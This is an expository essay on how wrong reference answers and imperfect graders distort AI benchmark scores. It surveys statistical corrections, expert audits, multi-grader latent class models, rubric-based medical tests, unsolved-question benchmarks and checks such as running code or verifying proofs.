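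The physics audit has this weakness on four of its six benchmarks. Experts checked every question in CMT-Benchmark, so it gives an idea of how much a narrower check can miss. GPT-5.6 Sol had at least one accepted answer on 36 of the 50 questions, so an audit of complete failures would have covered only 14. Since 30 questions were faulty, it would have missed at least 16 of them. Some of the accepted answers to faulty questions may have been deserved, because many of the faults were missing assumptions that the model may have guessed correctly.

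The choice of questions can also favour one model over another. Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.6 Sol on PHYBench by 46.5% to 26.5% before the audit, and trailed it by 89.9% to 90.2% afterwards. Most of this change probably came from replacing the grader. But the auditors deleted only faulty questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, and kept any that Gemini had lost marks on but GPT-5.6 Sol had passed. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in their own audit, because they changed only labels that several versions of GPT-5.5 had disputed. As a check, they looked at models outside the GPT-5.5 family, which also gained about 3 points from the corrections.

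The bias is probably modest for physics formulas, since a model is unlikely to arrive at the same wrong formula by chance. It could be much larger for reference answers from forums, where the model and the reference are more likely to make the same mistake.

Auditors can fix this by also checking a random sample of the matches, mixed in with the failures so that reviewers don't know which are which. If a model matched 700 references and experts find 3 undeserved matches in a random sample of 60, about 35 of the 700 are probably undeserved. The small sample leaves a wide margin of error, but checking matches at least allows the score to go down. Philippov and colleagues say that estimating the errors outside their flagged items would take such a random sample, but they did not take one, and 4,554 of their labels remain unchecked.

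## The case for correcting reference errors with statistics

Having experts check a random sample can show how often the references cause grading errors and in which direction. An evaluator can then correct a model's overall score without finding every wrong reference. Epidemiologists have done this since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from tests that are sometimes wrong.

"Grader" here means whatever passes or fails an answer. With forum data, the grader is usually a community answer plus the program or LLM judge that compares the model's answer with it.

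### From pass rate to true accuracy

Two rates describe how a grader errs. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of truly correct answers it passes, and its false-positive rate, a, is the share of truly wrong answers it passes. Wrong references lower sensitivity because correct answers contradict them and fail. They raise the false-positive rate when the model makes the same mistake as the reference.

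Let t be the model's true accuracy. Correct answers make up a share t of all its answers and pass at rate s. Wrong answers make up the remaining 1 − t and pass at rate a. The observed pass rate is therefore

r = s·t + a·(1 − t).

Solving for t gives

t = (r − a) / (s − a).

Suppose the grader passes 80% of correct answers (s = 0.80) and 5% of wrong answers (a = 0.05), and the model passes on 74% of the questions. Its true accuracy is then (0.74 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.92. Of 1,000 answers, 920 are correct and 736 of those pass, while 80 are wrong and 4 of those pass, which makes 740 passes. The grader failed 184 correct answers and passed 4 wrong ones, so the raw score is 18 points too low.

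The correction comes from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978), which showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill. Dorner and Hardt's formula for questions with two possible answers is a special case where s is the accuracy of the references and a is one minus that accuracy. On open-ended questions, a is usually much lower, because a model can be wrong in many ways and only some of them match the reference's mistake.

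The formula sometimes gives impossible results. If s is 0.80 and a model passes on 82% of the questions, the formula puts its true accuracy at 103%. A grader that passes 80% of correct answers and a smaller share of wrong ones should not pass 82% of all answers. Either the result is due to chance or the estimates of s and a do not fit the model being tested. This could easily happen with today's strongest models, because they get nearly everything right, so their pass rates are close to s.

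### How certain the corrected figure is

In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply the formula to rapid HIV test results from 225 pregnant people in East Africa. Twelve of them (5.3%) tested positive. In an earlier validation study of a rapid test common in the region, that test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false positive among 32 people without HIV. The corrected estimate of HIV prevalence is 2.4%.

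But the corrected estimate's standard error, roughly the typical size of the error due to chance, is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 32 uninfected people in the validation study. If two of them had tested positive instead of one, the corrected estimate would have been below zero.

The same thing can happen when experts estimate s and a for a forum-based test. Suppose they estimate s from n₁ correct answers and a from n₀ wrong ones, and the grader scores N answers in total. The square of the standard error is then approximately

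[ r(1 − r)/N + t²·s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − t)²·a(1 − a)/n₀ ] / (s − a)².

The whole expression is divided by the square of the gap between s and a, so the uncertainty grows quickly as the gap narrows. The table keeps t at 92% and s at 0.80, with 1,000 graded answers and 100 expert-checked answers of each kind.

| False-positive rate a | Gap s − a | Pass rate r | Standard error of corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
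| 0.05 | 0.75 | 74.0% | 5 points |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 76.0% | 8 points |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 78.4% | 20 points |

If a were also 0.80, every model would pass 80% of the time regardless of its accuracy, so no formula could recover that accuracy.

Even in the first row, running the model on a million more questions would reduce the standard error only from 5.2 points to 4.9, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the experts' estimate of s. If the experts had instead graded 200 randomly chosen answers from the model, and the evaluator had ignored the references, the standard error would have been about 2 points.

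Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested how often using a model as a judge reduces expert work. Eight models each judged the answers of the other seven on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, making 56 pairs of judge and judged model. In just 6 pairs, correcting the judge's verdicts required fewer human labels than having people grade a random sample. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, it never did. These counts favor the judges because they exclude the cost of running the judge models.

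A judge with high accuracy can still be of little use. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but GPT-5.5 was right on about 81% of the questions, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored almost as well. Correcting Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts would have taken four times as many human labels as grading the answers directly.

The alternative is to improve how the audited answers are chosen. Choi and colleagues grouped answers by the model's stated confidence, then sampled from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error in GPT-5.5's estimated accuracy was 2.5 points, only slightly better than the roughly 2.8 points a plain random sample would give. Sampling equally from every group was worse than either, at 4.6 points, because it used too many labels on small groups.

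The correction makes more sense when someone has already carefully measured s and a, or when the same measurements can be used for many models. Reusing them requires the grader to treat those models alike.

### Why the errors may not cancel in a comparison

The grader's bias for a given model is the pass rate minus the true accuracy:

b = a(1 − t) − (1 − s)t.

The first term counts wrong answers that pass, and the second counts correct answers that fail. For two models, the observed gap is

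r₁ − r₂ = (t₁ − t₂) + (b₁ − b₂).

The biases cancel only if they are equal, and they usually differ even when the grader has the same error rates for both models. With equal error rates, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by s − a, and the models stay in the same order, as with Dorner and Hardt's two-answer questions. If s is 0.80 and a is 0.05, a true lead of 20 points is measured as 15.

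Unequal error rates are a more serious problem. Suppose two models are both 80% accurate, but the grader passes 90% of the first one's correct answers and only 80% of the second one's, perhaps because the first phrases its answers like forum posts. If the grader also passes 5% of each model's wrong answers, the pass rates are 73% and 65%, so the first model appears 8 points better even though the two are equally accurate. Differences like this can even place a less accurate model above a more accurate one.

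*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) derives the formula for the gap and measures the distortion in a study of how prompts affect models. Six models answered questions about nonexistent cities, films and scientists, then received various follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer labelled whether each reply made an unsupported claim about the invented subject.

The scorer had a high F1 score, 0.916 out of 1, on a balanced sample of 288 replies. F1 falls when a scorer raises false alarms or misses true cases. But the false-positive rate varied by prompt, from 2.6% (1 reply in 38) to 33.3% (7 in 21). Chance could explain some of that spread, since there were so few replies per prompt.

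Crayton then compared prompts on the same 300 combinations of model and question. The scorer measured 9.3 points more unsupported claims after a follow-up that expressed certainty than after a neutral one. A separate LLM rater measured a difference of only 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.2 to 7.8. In a second comparison, the difference fell from 11.3 points with the scorer to 7.0 with the rater, and in a third it hardly changed.

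For the second comparison, Crayton also tried the Rogan–Gladen correction with separate error rates for each prompt. The result, 3.2 points with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, was too uncertain to use because each prompt had only 48 replies from which to estimate those rates.

No human labelled any of these replies, so the study doesn't establish which grader was right, though a third model also put the first difference at 2.3 points, as the rater had. The study also suggests that a better way to compare two models on forum questions is to have experts grade both models' answers to the same random sample of questions. The gap between the expert grades then needs no correction, and the evaluator can use it to see how far the forum references distort the comparison.

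### Adding an expert audit to the full set

An evaluator can correct a model's score without s and a by having experts audit a random sample of the answers being scored. Suppose 74% of a model's 1,000 answers pass when graded against the references. Experts grade a random 100 of these answers without seeing the earlier grades, and pass 91. Only 75 of the same 100 had passed against the references, so grading against the references understated the model's accuracy by 16 points in the sample. Adding 16 points to the full set's 74% gives a corrected estimate of 90%.

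This is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The sum can also start from the experts' figure:

0.91 + (0.74 − 0.75) = 0.90.

The pass rate against the references was slightly higher for the audited answers than for the full set, which suggests the sample happened to contain slightly too many good answers. The method therefore subtracts one percentage point from the experts' 91%.

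The great strength of statistical correction is that it requires no assumptions about how the references err. They can be outdated, be biased towards one model's style, or contain the same mistakes as the model, as long as the experts recognise those mistakes. The correction does require that the sample is random and that the experts are right. If they believe the same myth as the forum, the corrected score will still reflect that myth.

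Surprisingly, the corrected 90% is less certain than the experts' own 91%. Suppose the 100 audited answers divide as follows.

| | References pass | References fail |
|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 74 | 17 |
| Experts fail | 1 | 8 |

The experts' estimate of 91% has a standard error of about 3 points, and the corrected estimate of 90% has one of about 4. The experts' grades differ from the reference-based grades on 18 answers, which is too many for the reference-based grades on the other 900 to help much. Adding those grades at full weight introduces more noise than information.

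A refinement called PPI++ solves this by giving the references less weight. It multiplies the adjustment in brackets by a number λ, chosen to minimize the uncertainty. Here the best λ is about 0.3, which changes the estimate to 90.7% and lowers its standard error to 2.6 points. Without the forum references, experts would have to grade about 124 answers instead of 100 to get the same standard error.

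The correction helps more when the references are more accurate. If a model is right half the time and the references disagree with experts on only 5% of its answers, the full-weight correction cuts the standard error of a 100-answer audit from 5 points to under 3. The method therefore helps least when a strong model is graded against poor references, which is the case that motivates it.

Prediction-powered inference also corrects only the total. It doesn't show which of the 900 unaudited grades are wrong, and a sample of 100 will usually contain no example of a harm that occurs once in a thousand answers.

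### Reusing error rates across models

This method requires a separate audit for each model. An evaluator with many models could save work by measuring the grader's error rates once and applying them to every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this shortcut on two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On MMLU-Pro's biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table gives each method's estimate of that lead in points, with 95% intervals, for two LLM judges.

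| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate audits | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw scores wrongly favoured Qwen over Gemma, and the shared correction made this error much worse. Both judges were far better at telling right from wrong in Qwen's answers than in Gemma's. For Mistral Large, the gap s − a (Youden's J) was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Because the correction divides by this gap, a small mistake in the error rates becomes a large one in the result. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but produced intervals too wide to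 use. Only PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it greatly overstated the lead.

The results on the maths questions were less extreme. The two models were practically tied, and each judge's J differed so little between them that the difference could be chance. Correcting with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ came within about a point of the true gap. Finding no clear difference in J is therefore not enough to justify using the same error rates for both models.

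Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each model before trusting any correction. In forum-based tests, one model may have learned more of the forum's mistakes than the others. Its false-positive rate will then be higher, and error rates measured on another model won't reflect that.

### Estimating errors without any experts

When trustworthy grades are unavailable or too expensive, an evaluator can compare several imperfect graders and infer their error rates from how they agree and disagree. This is a latent class model, "latent" because nobody observes which answers are correct.

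*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the standard method for errors in patient records. The method works as follows when applied to graders that pass or fail a model's answers.

1. Guess how likely each answer is to be correct, for example by taking the share of graders that passed it.
2. Treat these guesses as if they were true, and estimate the model's accuracy and each grader's s and a.
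3. Use those estimates to recalculate how likely each answer is to be correct, giving more weight to the better graders.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 can overrule a majority. Suppose half of all answers are correct. Grader A has s = 0.95 and a = 0.05, while B and C each have s = 0.70 and a = 0.40. A passes an answer, but B and C fail it. The probability that an answer is correct and receives these grades is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.043, and the probability that it is wrong and receives them is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.009. The answer is therefore correct with probability 0.043 / (0.043 + 0.009), or about 83%.

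This set-up needs at least three graders. With three, each answer produces one of eight patterns of passes and fails. The shares of these patterns add up to one, so the data contain seven free counts, enough to match the seven unknowns (s and a for each grader, plus the model's accuracy). Two graders produce only three free counts for five unknowns, so many different sets of error rates fit the same data equally well.

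Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found a way to estimate error rates with only two tests. They considered new medical tests that doctors had to judge against an older, imperfect one. Treating the older test as perfect makes the new one look worse than it is. They cite a 1971 comparison in which a computer's diagnoses looked worse because physicians' diagnoses counted as correct.

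Their solution is to apply both tests to two populations with different rates of the disease. Each population supplies three independent counts, six in all. If the tests have the same error rates in both populations, there are also six unknowns: two error rates for each test and the share of ill people in each population.

Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had tuberculosis. The tests missed an estimated 3.4% and 3.1% of cases, close to the 3.0% and 3.3% found in an earlier study of 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture. That study did not check the false-positive rates.

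For programming questions, the two graders could be an accepted Stack Overflow answer and automatic tests that run the code. The two populations could be easy and hard questions, or a strong and a weak model. But using two models requires each grader to have the same error rates for both, an assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology test.

For every solution that fits the data, another also fits with the right and wrong answers swapped. To rule out the swapped solution, an evaluator must assume that at least one grader passes correct answers more often than wrong ones. This assumption is usually safe, though less so on a topic where a forum mostly repeats a myth.

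### When graders make the same mistakes

All of these calculations rely on conditional independence. It means that, once an answer's true status is fixed, one grader's verdict gives no clue to another's. Two graders should agree on a wrong answer only as often as chance would produce. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. (Their own example used two skin tests, which fit that description less well.)

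Forum data make the assumption doubtful. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 700 correct and 300 wrong, and 100 of the wrong ones repeat popular forum myths. One of three graders uses the forum's accepted answers, and the other two are LLM judges trained on the same forum. All three pass the 700 correct answers and the 100 myths, and fail the other 200.

Suppose three graders trained on the same forum mark 1,000 of a model's answers and agree every time. The model is 70% accurate, but the graders all pass the same 100 of its 300 wrong answers. Dawid and Skene's method would conclude that the model is 80% accurate and that no grader ever errs, which fits the data perfectly. If the graders had made the same number of mistakes independently, all three would have passed only about 11 of the wrong answers, and their frequent disagreements would have exposed the errors. Adding a fourth grader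 trained on the same forum would not help, because it would pass the same wrong answers.

### Ten verdicts from one judge

Repeated verdicts from one LLM judge on the same question are hardly independent, though they are inexpensive to collect. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured this with seven open-weight models. Each model judged 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts, giving 52,500 judgments in total. People had already labelled whether each answer agreed with its reference.

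If ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer, n verdicts carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. On the part of the test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. More verdicts barely help, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ. With ρ at 0.8, ten verdicts are worth 1.22 and an unlimited number 1.25.

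A latent class model that ignores this correlation gives badly wrong estimates of a judge's accuracy. A judge that repeats itself passes most answers either all ten times or never, so the standard model estimates that it is almost perfectly accurate. Zhang and Martinez tested this model on 42 combinations of judge, prompt and question set. Its 95% intervals for the false-positive rate should have contained the value from the human labels in about 40 of these combinations, but contained it in none. The model also underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42.

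Their alternative, a beta-binomial model, gives each answer its own probability of passing, so a judge can be consistently wrong about one answer and consistently right about another. The model adds only one unknown, the correlation ρ, but requires five verdicts per answer instead of three. The judge must also pass correct answers more often than wrong ones.

On the balanced set, the new intervals contained the human value about 90% of the time. But they were twelve times as wide, averaging 53 percentage points, so an evaluator learns mainly that the verdicts contain little information. On the harder set, the intervals contained the human value only 57% of the time. Most of those misses came from judges that had not seen the reference answer and passed wrong answers at least as often as right ones. In simulations with a correlation of 0.90, the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates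 added up to 0.25, and even the new model underestimated that sum by 0.19 on average.

A few human labels helped far more. Where judges were better than chance, revealing the true labels for 10% of the answers cut the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12.2 percentage points to 2.7. This overstates the benefit a little, because the labelled answers had almost the same mix of right and wrong as the whole set, which a random sample would not guarantee.

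A more basic limit is that the model cannot detect errors in the forum references themselves, even from ten verdicts based on the same reference. The test counts an answer as correct when it agrees with the reference, so the model estimates how often the judge misreads the reference.

### Using different graders and allowing for shared causes

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, relax the independence assumption instead. Their method is for social scientists who use LLM-generated text labels in statistical analyses. It needs at least three imperfect graders, which may make the same mistakes as long as recorded features of each text, such as its length, topic or difficulty, explain the overlap.

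In a forum test, one such feature could be the age of the reference answer. If three graders' errors are correlated only because some references are outdated, those errors may be independent among answers of the same age. But no recorded feature is likely to show whether a popular belief is true.

The method first estimates each grader's s and a for texts with given features. It then turns each verdict x, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, into the number

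M = (x − a) / (s − a).

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula for a single answer. With s at 0.80 and a at 0.05, a pass counts as 1.27 and a fail as −0.07. If 74% of the answers pass, these numbers average 0.92, the true accuracy in the first example. Egami and Shin combine three graders as

M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃.

The average is still right, and small mistakes in the estimated error rates now largely cancel out.

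The method was first tested in a simulation based on 12,973 political advertisements, in which the independence assumption held by design. The simulation estimated how the tone of advertisements differed between Facebook and television. Treating the majority vote of three graders as the truth gave 95% intervals that contained the right answer in only 1.8% of runs, compared with 94.8% for the new method.

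The second test used real data, where nobody knew whether the assumption held. Three LLM graders labelled whether each of 1,412 online complaints in China accused prefecture-level officials of wrongdoing, and the analysis estimated how such accusations affected the chance that a complaint was reported upwards. The estimated effect was −1.04 with expert labels for every complaint and −0.84 with the new method, while estimates from single LLMs ranged from −1.87 to −0.39. Over 500 resamples, the new method's 95% intervals contained the expert result 86% of the time, compared with 98% for a method related to prediction-powered inference that used 500 expert labels. The new method therefore did much better than any single LLM, but its intervals were too narrow.

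An evaluator can't check independence with only three graders, because seven unknowns can generally reproduce seven free counts. A fourth grader raises the free counts to 15 and the unknowns to nine, leaving six more counts than unknowns. The evaluator can then check whether the fitted model reproduces the observed patterns and whether different sets of three graders lead to the same result. Passing these checks doesn't prove independence, because graders that all repeat the same forum myths would also pass.

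Graders that are likely to make different mistakes are therefore more useful than the most accurate ones. Egami and Shin suggest combining models from different companies, treating models from the same family as one grader, and adding human graders even if they are less accurate than the LLMs. If independence is still in serious doubt, they recommend collecting some expert labels. Even a small random sample lets an evaluator test the independence assumption and correct the estimate without relying on it.

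## The case for grading without a reference answer

Expert audits and the corrections based on them work only if the experts can tell which answers are right. Fewer people can do this as models improve, so some evaluators want to stop comparing model answers with reference answers.

A model that copies a forum's answers scores 100% when graded against them, so a model that corrects the forum's mistakes scores lower. Kaul and Khurshid (2026) make a similar complaint about medical AI in *Position*, arguing that treating human opinion as ground truth makes it hard to achieve, or even recognise, performance better than any human expert's.

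Evaluators have tried replacing the reference answer with rubrics, with LLM judges that look for mistakes, and with direct checks such as running code.

### Scoring with a rubric

The best-known rubric test is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries wrote the criteria for grading the replies. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese test, counts 48,562 criteria in HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation.

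According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, some of the conversations were synthetic and others came from people deliberately testing models' limits. None came from forums, but the method would also suit forum questions. Physicians could write criteria for questions from r/AskDocs without using any of the replies.

Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, and GPT-4.1 decides whether a reply meets it. As Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, explain, the score for a conversation is

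(points for the criteria met) / (most points available).

Suppose someone has felt dizzy since starting the antidepressant sertraline and asks whether to stop taking it tonight. An invented rubric could grade two replies as follows.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against stopping suddenly | 8 | met | not met |
| Suggests contacting the prescriber | 6 | met | met |
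| Asks about other medicines | 4 | not met | not met |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | 2 | not met | met |
| Tells the person to stop tonight | −9 | not met | met |
| Score | | 14/20 = 0.70 | −1/20 = −0.05 |

Listing what a good reply should contain is often easier than writing one, so a rubric can describe a better answer than its writers would have given.

Physicians often disagreed about whether a reply met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 34 widely used criteria. Two to five physicians judged each pairing of reply and criterion, and they were split on 22.5% of the pairings. This is better than chance, but not by a large margin, because the physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time. OpenAI's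 own analysis, which presumably measured agreement differently, found 55% to 75% agreement, both among physicians and between physicians and GPT-4.1.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the test's conversations are written. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. But these flaws explained about 3% of the variation, so clearer conversations would help only a little.

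### How physicians' own answers scored

Since no human reply serves as the standard, OpenAI could also grade replies written by physicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that unaided physicians scored below the models of September 2024 but could improve those models' replies by editing them. By April 2025, unedited replies from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored those written by physicians. OpenAI cautions that physicians don't normally write chat-style replies, so the format may favour the models.

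HealthBench Professional, a harder version from April 2026, has 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria. The physicians who wrote replies for it had unlimited time and internet access. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores out of 100.

| Author of the replies | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
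| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

OpenAI built both the test and the top-scoring system, which is a reason for some caution. But about a third of the conversations came from physicians looking for models' weaknesses, which probably lowered the models' scores more than the physicians' scores. If the physicians' replies had been the reference answers, no model could have scored higher than the physicians.

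### Questions that nobody has answered

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids wrong reference answers by using questions that have no answers. UQ, short for "unsolved questions", takes its 500 questions from Stack Exchange. The table shows how many questions remained at each stage of building the test and then grading the models.

| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Unanswered on 80 Stack Exchange sites | about 3,000,000 |
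| Left after rules on age, views and votes | 33,916 |
| Left after screening by LLMs | 7,685 |
| Left after human review | 500 |
| At least one model's answer passed the automatic validator | 144 |
| People checked the answers | 91 |
| People confirmed an answer as correct | 10 |

UQ's rules kept questions that were at least two years old, had no replies, and had enough views and upvotes for their site. GPT-4o then tried to answer each one, and a second model, o4-mini, assessed the question and the attempt. Each question had to be clear and solvable in principle, with an objective answer. The attempt also had to have an estimated chance of being right of at most 40%, and experts had to have an estimated chance of solving the question of at most 70%. Human reviewers made the final selection, but for many sites they took the questions with the most votes, so UQ still relies on the community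 to choose questions, though not answers.

The validator is a series of prompts to o3 that tries to rule out wrong answers.

1. It infers what question the answer seems to address and compares this with the real question.
2. It looks for factual, logical and arithmetic errors.
3. It judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

The model repeats each check three times, and an answer must pass every time. The hope is that checking an answer is easier than finding one. On Humanity's Last Exam, o3 correctly answered about 20% of the questions but correctly judged 65% of other models' answers.

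Nie and colleagues tested the full validator on questions from that exam, with the reference answers hidden. Its verdicts were right 82% of the time, but rejecting every answer would have been right 87% of the time because so few answers were correct. The reported percentages imply that the validator passed 71 answers, of which 22 were correct, and rejected another 42 correct answers. A pass raised the chance that an answer was correct from 13% to 31%, so the validator helps reviewers decide what to read first but can't replace them.

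On UQ itself, experts or the people who had originally asked the questions confirmed answers to only 10 of the 91 questions they checked. This probably understates the models' success a little, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than right. Many of the wrong answers cited sources that don't exist, and the validator could not look them up.

Human checking seems to have stalled since then. In June 2026, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* still listed only ten solved questions, and its latest news item was from August 2025. It ranked nine models, none of them from 2026. GPT-5 had passed the validator on 88 questions, more than any other model, but had no confirmed answers. That may only mean nobody had checked its answers.

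### Running code and checking proofs

Sometimes an evaluator can test an answer directly. For example, they can run a string-reversing program on "abc" and see whether it returns "cba". The result doesn't depend on which method the accepted answer on Stack Overflow uses. The same test can show that an accepted answer no longer works.

But a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. A common way to reverse a string in JavaScript works on "abc" but garbles most emoji, because it splits each one into two meaningless halves. The tests won't reveal this bug unless someone thinks to include an emoji.

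Mathematical proofs allow a stricter check. In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that a model found the arguments and then translated each into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. Lean users mark unproved steps with the word "sorry", and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that these proofs contain no such steps.

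The problems had been open for at least a decade, so nobody could have supplied reference answers. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem, but this is usually much easier than checking the whole proof.

The community questions listed in UQ's *All Questions* vary widely in how an answer could be checked without a reference. One programmer asks whether the precision of a calculation depends on the processor, which someone could test by running the code on several processors. Another person wants to recreate a glossary style with a new LaTeX package, and can compile the suggested code and look at the result. Many of the mathematics questions ask for a proof or a counterexample. Someone trying to identify a half-remembered book about a continent-sized, X-shaped alien could probably recognise it when they saw it.

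By contrast, no program can check an answer about how animals adapt to a deaf member of their group. The same is true of most questions on r/explainlikeimfive and nearly all requests for personal advice. In medicine, the closest equivalent to running code is checking what happened to patients. Kaul and Khurshid want evaluators to use records of real treatments and their outcomes instead of experts' opinions. This is slower than running code, and the results are harder to interpret because doctors often give sicker patients different treatments.

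### Errors that a rubric misses

When an answer can't be checked directly, the main alternative to a reference answer is usually a rubric, and rubric writers make mistakes too. Dixit and Hosseini had five LLMs look for flaws in HealthBench Professional's criteria. For 56% of the criteria, a majority of the five judged that the criterion graded the wrong thing, made a false assumption or was needlessly strict. But the LLMs often disagreed about which criteria were faulty, and no clinician checked their verdicts. *GAPS* (2025), which derives its own rubrics from guidelines, criticises HealthBench for having no formal link to medical evidence. A criterion without such a link may still be right, however, and Kaul and Khurshid think guidelines have serious limits as ground truth.

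The omissions in a rubric may matter more than what it includes. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had o3 answer questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third medical test. A second model, which did not see the rubric, inserted one medical error into a copy of each answer. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80% of their reviews judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

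Farrow and colleagues then scored both versions with each test's own rubric and grader. On all three tests, the most common result was a tie. Counting each tie as half a win, the original beat the faulty copy in about 60% of HealthBench pairs, where guessing would give 50%. On HealthBench Professional, which averages only about two criteria per conversation, the result was close to 50%.

The rubrics caught errors in urgency or choice of treatment more often, because the physicians had anticipated these. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, even though the clinicians agreed unanimously that some such types of error matter. Under the sertraline rubric above, a reply could give a hundred times the correct dose and lose no points, because no criterion mentions a dose.

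More specific criteria help. In a separate experiment with 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers, Farrow and colleagues used detailed rubrics in which 79% of the criteria concerned particular facts. Removing those criteria raised the share of ties on the hardest pairs from 3.6% to 39%. But the model that wrote the rubrics had seen information about the correct answers, so the rubrics that caught errors best contained something close to a reference answer.

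A grader can also search for outside evidence. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 pairs of answers that had tied under the HealthBench rubrics. An automatic fact-checker split each answer into claims and searched for evidence on each one. It flagged about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody checked how many of those flagged claims were real mistakes.

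Defenders of rubrics can fairly reply that reference answers also miss errors in details they don't cover. If a forum reply mentions no dose, a grader can't use it to catch a wrong one. A faulty criterion also affects only its own points, and test builders can remove it without rewriting the rest of the rubric, whereas a wrong reference can invalidate the whole grade.

Some evidence suggests that flaws in rubrics don't change how models rank. Dixit and Hosseini took criteria that award full points for meeting "at least one of the following" requirements, or only for meeting all of them, and split each into separate criteria that shared its points. They then had the same grader rescore the same replies. Six models' scores on HealthBench Professional fell by 1.7 to 2.9 points with one grader and by 0.6 to 2.2 with another, but their order stayed the same. This covers only one kind of flaw,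 and a criterion that repeats a popular myth could still favour whichever model had learned the myth.

### What the judge doesn't know

A criterion such as "gives accurate information" leaves the judge to decide what is accurate. In Farrow and colleagues' study, judges using such generic criteria did little better than guessing at telling the original answers from the faulty copies. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites earlier work showing that vague criteria can also lead people to grade by overall impression, which makes it easier for confident, polished writing to win points.

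LLM judges have similar weaknesses. They are known to prefer longer answers, and they overrated counselling answers in Li and colleagues' study. Using several judges doesn't necessarily help. Ba, Mancenido and Pan found in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) that the majority verdict of a panel of LLM judges was wrong on 19% to 37% of items, depending on the test.

Grading without a reference removes one source of error, since judges often defer to a reference even when it is false. More thorough checking can also reduce favouritism. When Nie and colleagues used simple prompts, Gemini strongly overrated its own answers, and OpenAI's models overrated each other's. Their full validator largely removed this bias.

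Even so, a weak judge can't be trusted to rank models. Nie and colleagues ranked five models with six validators of different strengths, and four of the models came first at least once. Only the strongest validator produced the correct order. On unanswered questions, an evaluator couldn't know which validator's ranking was correct, so Nie and colleagues don't use validators alone to rank models.

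### No comparison with human help

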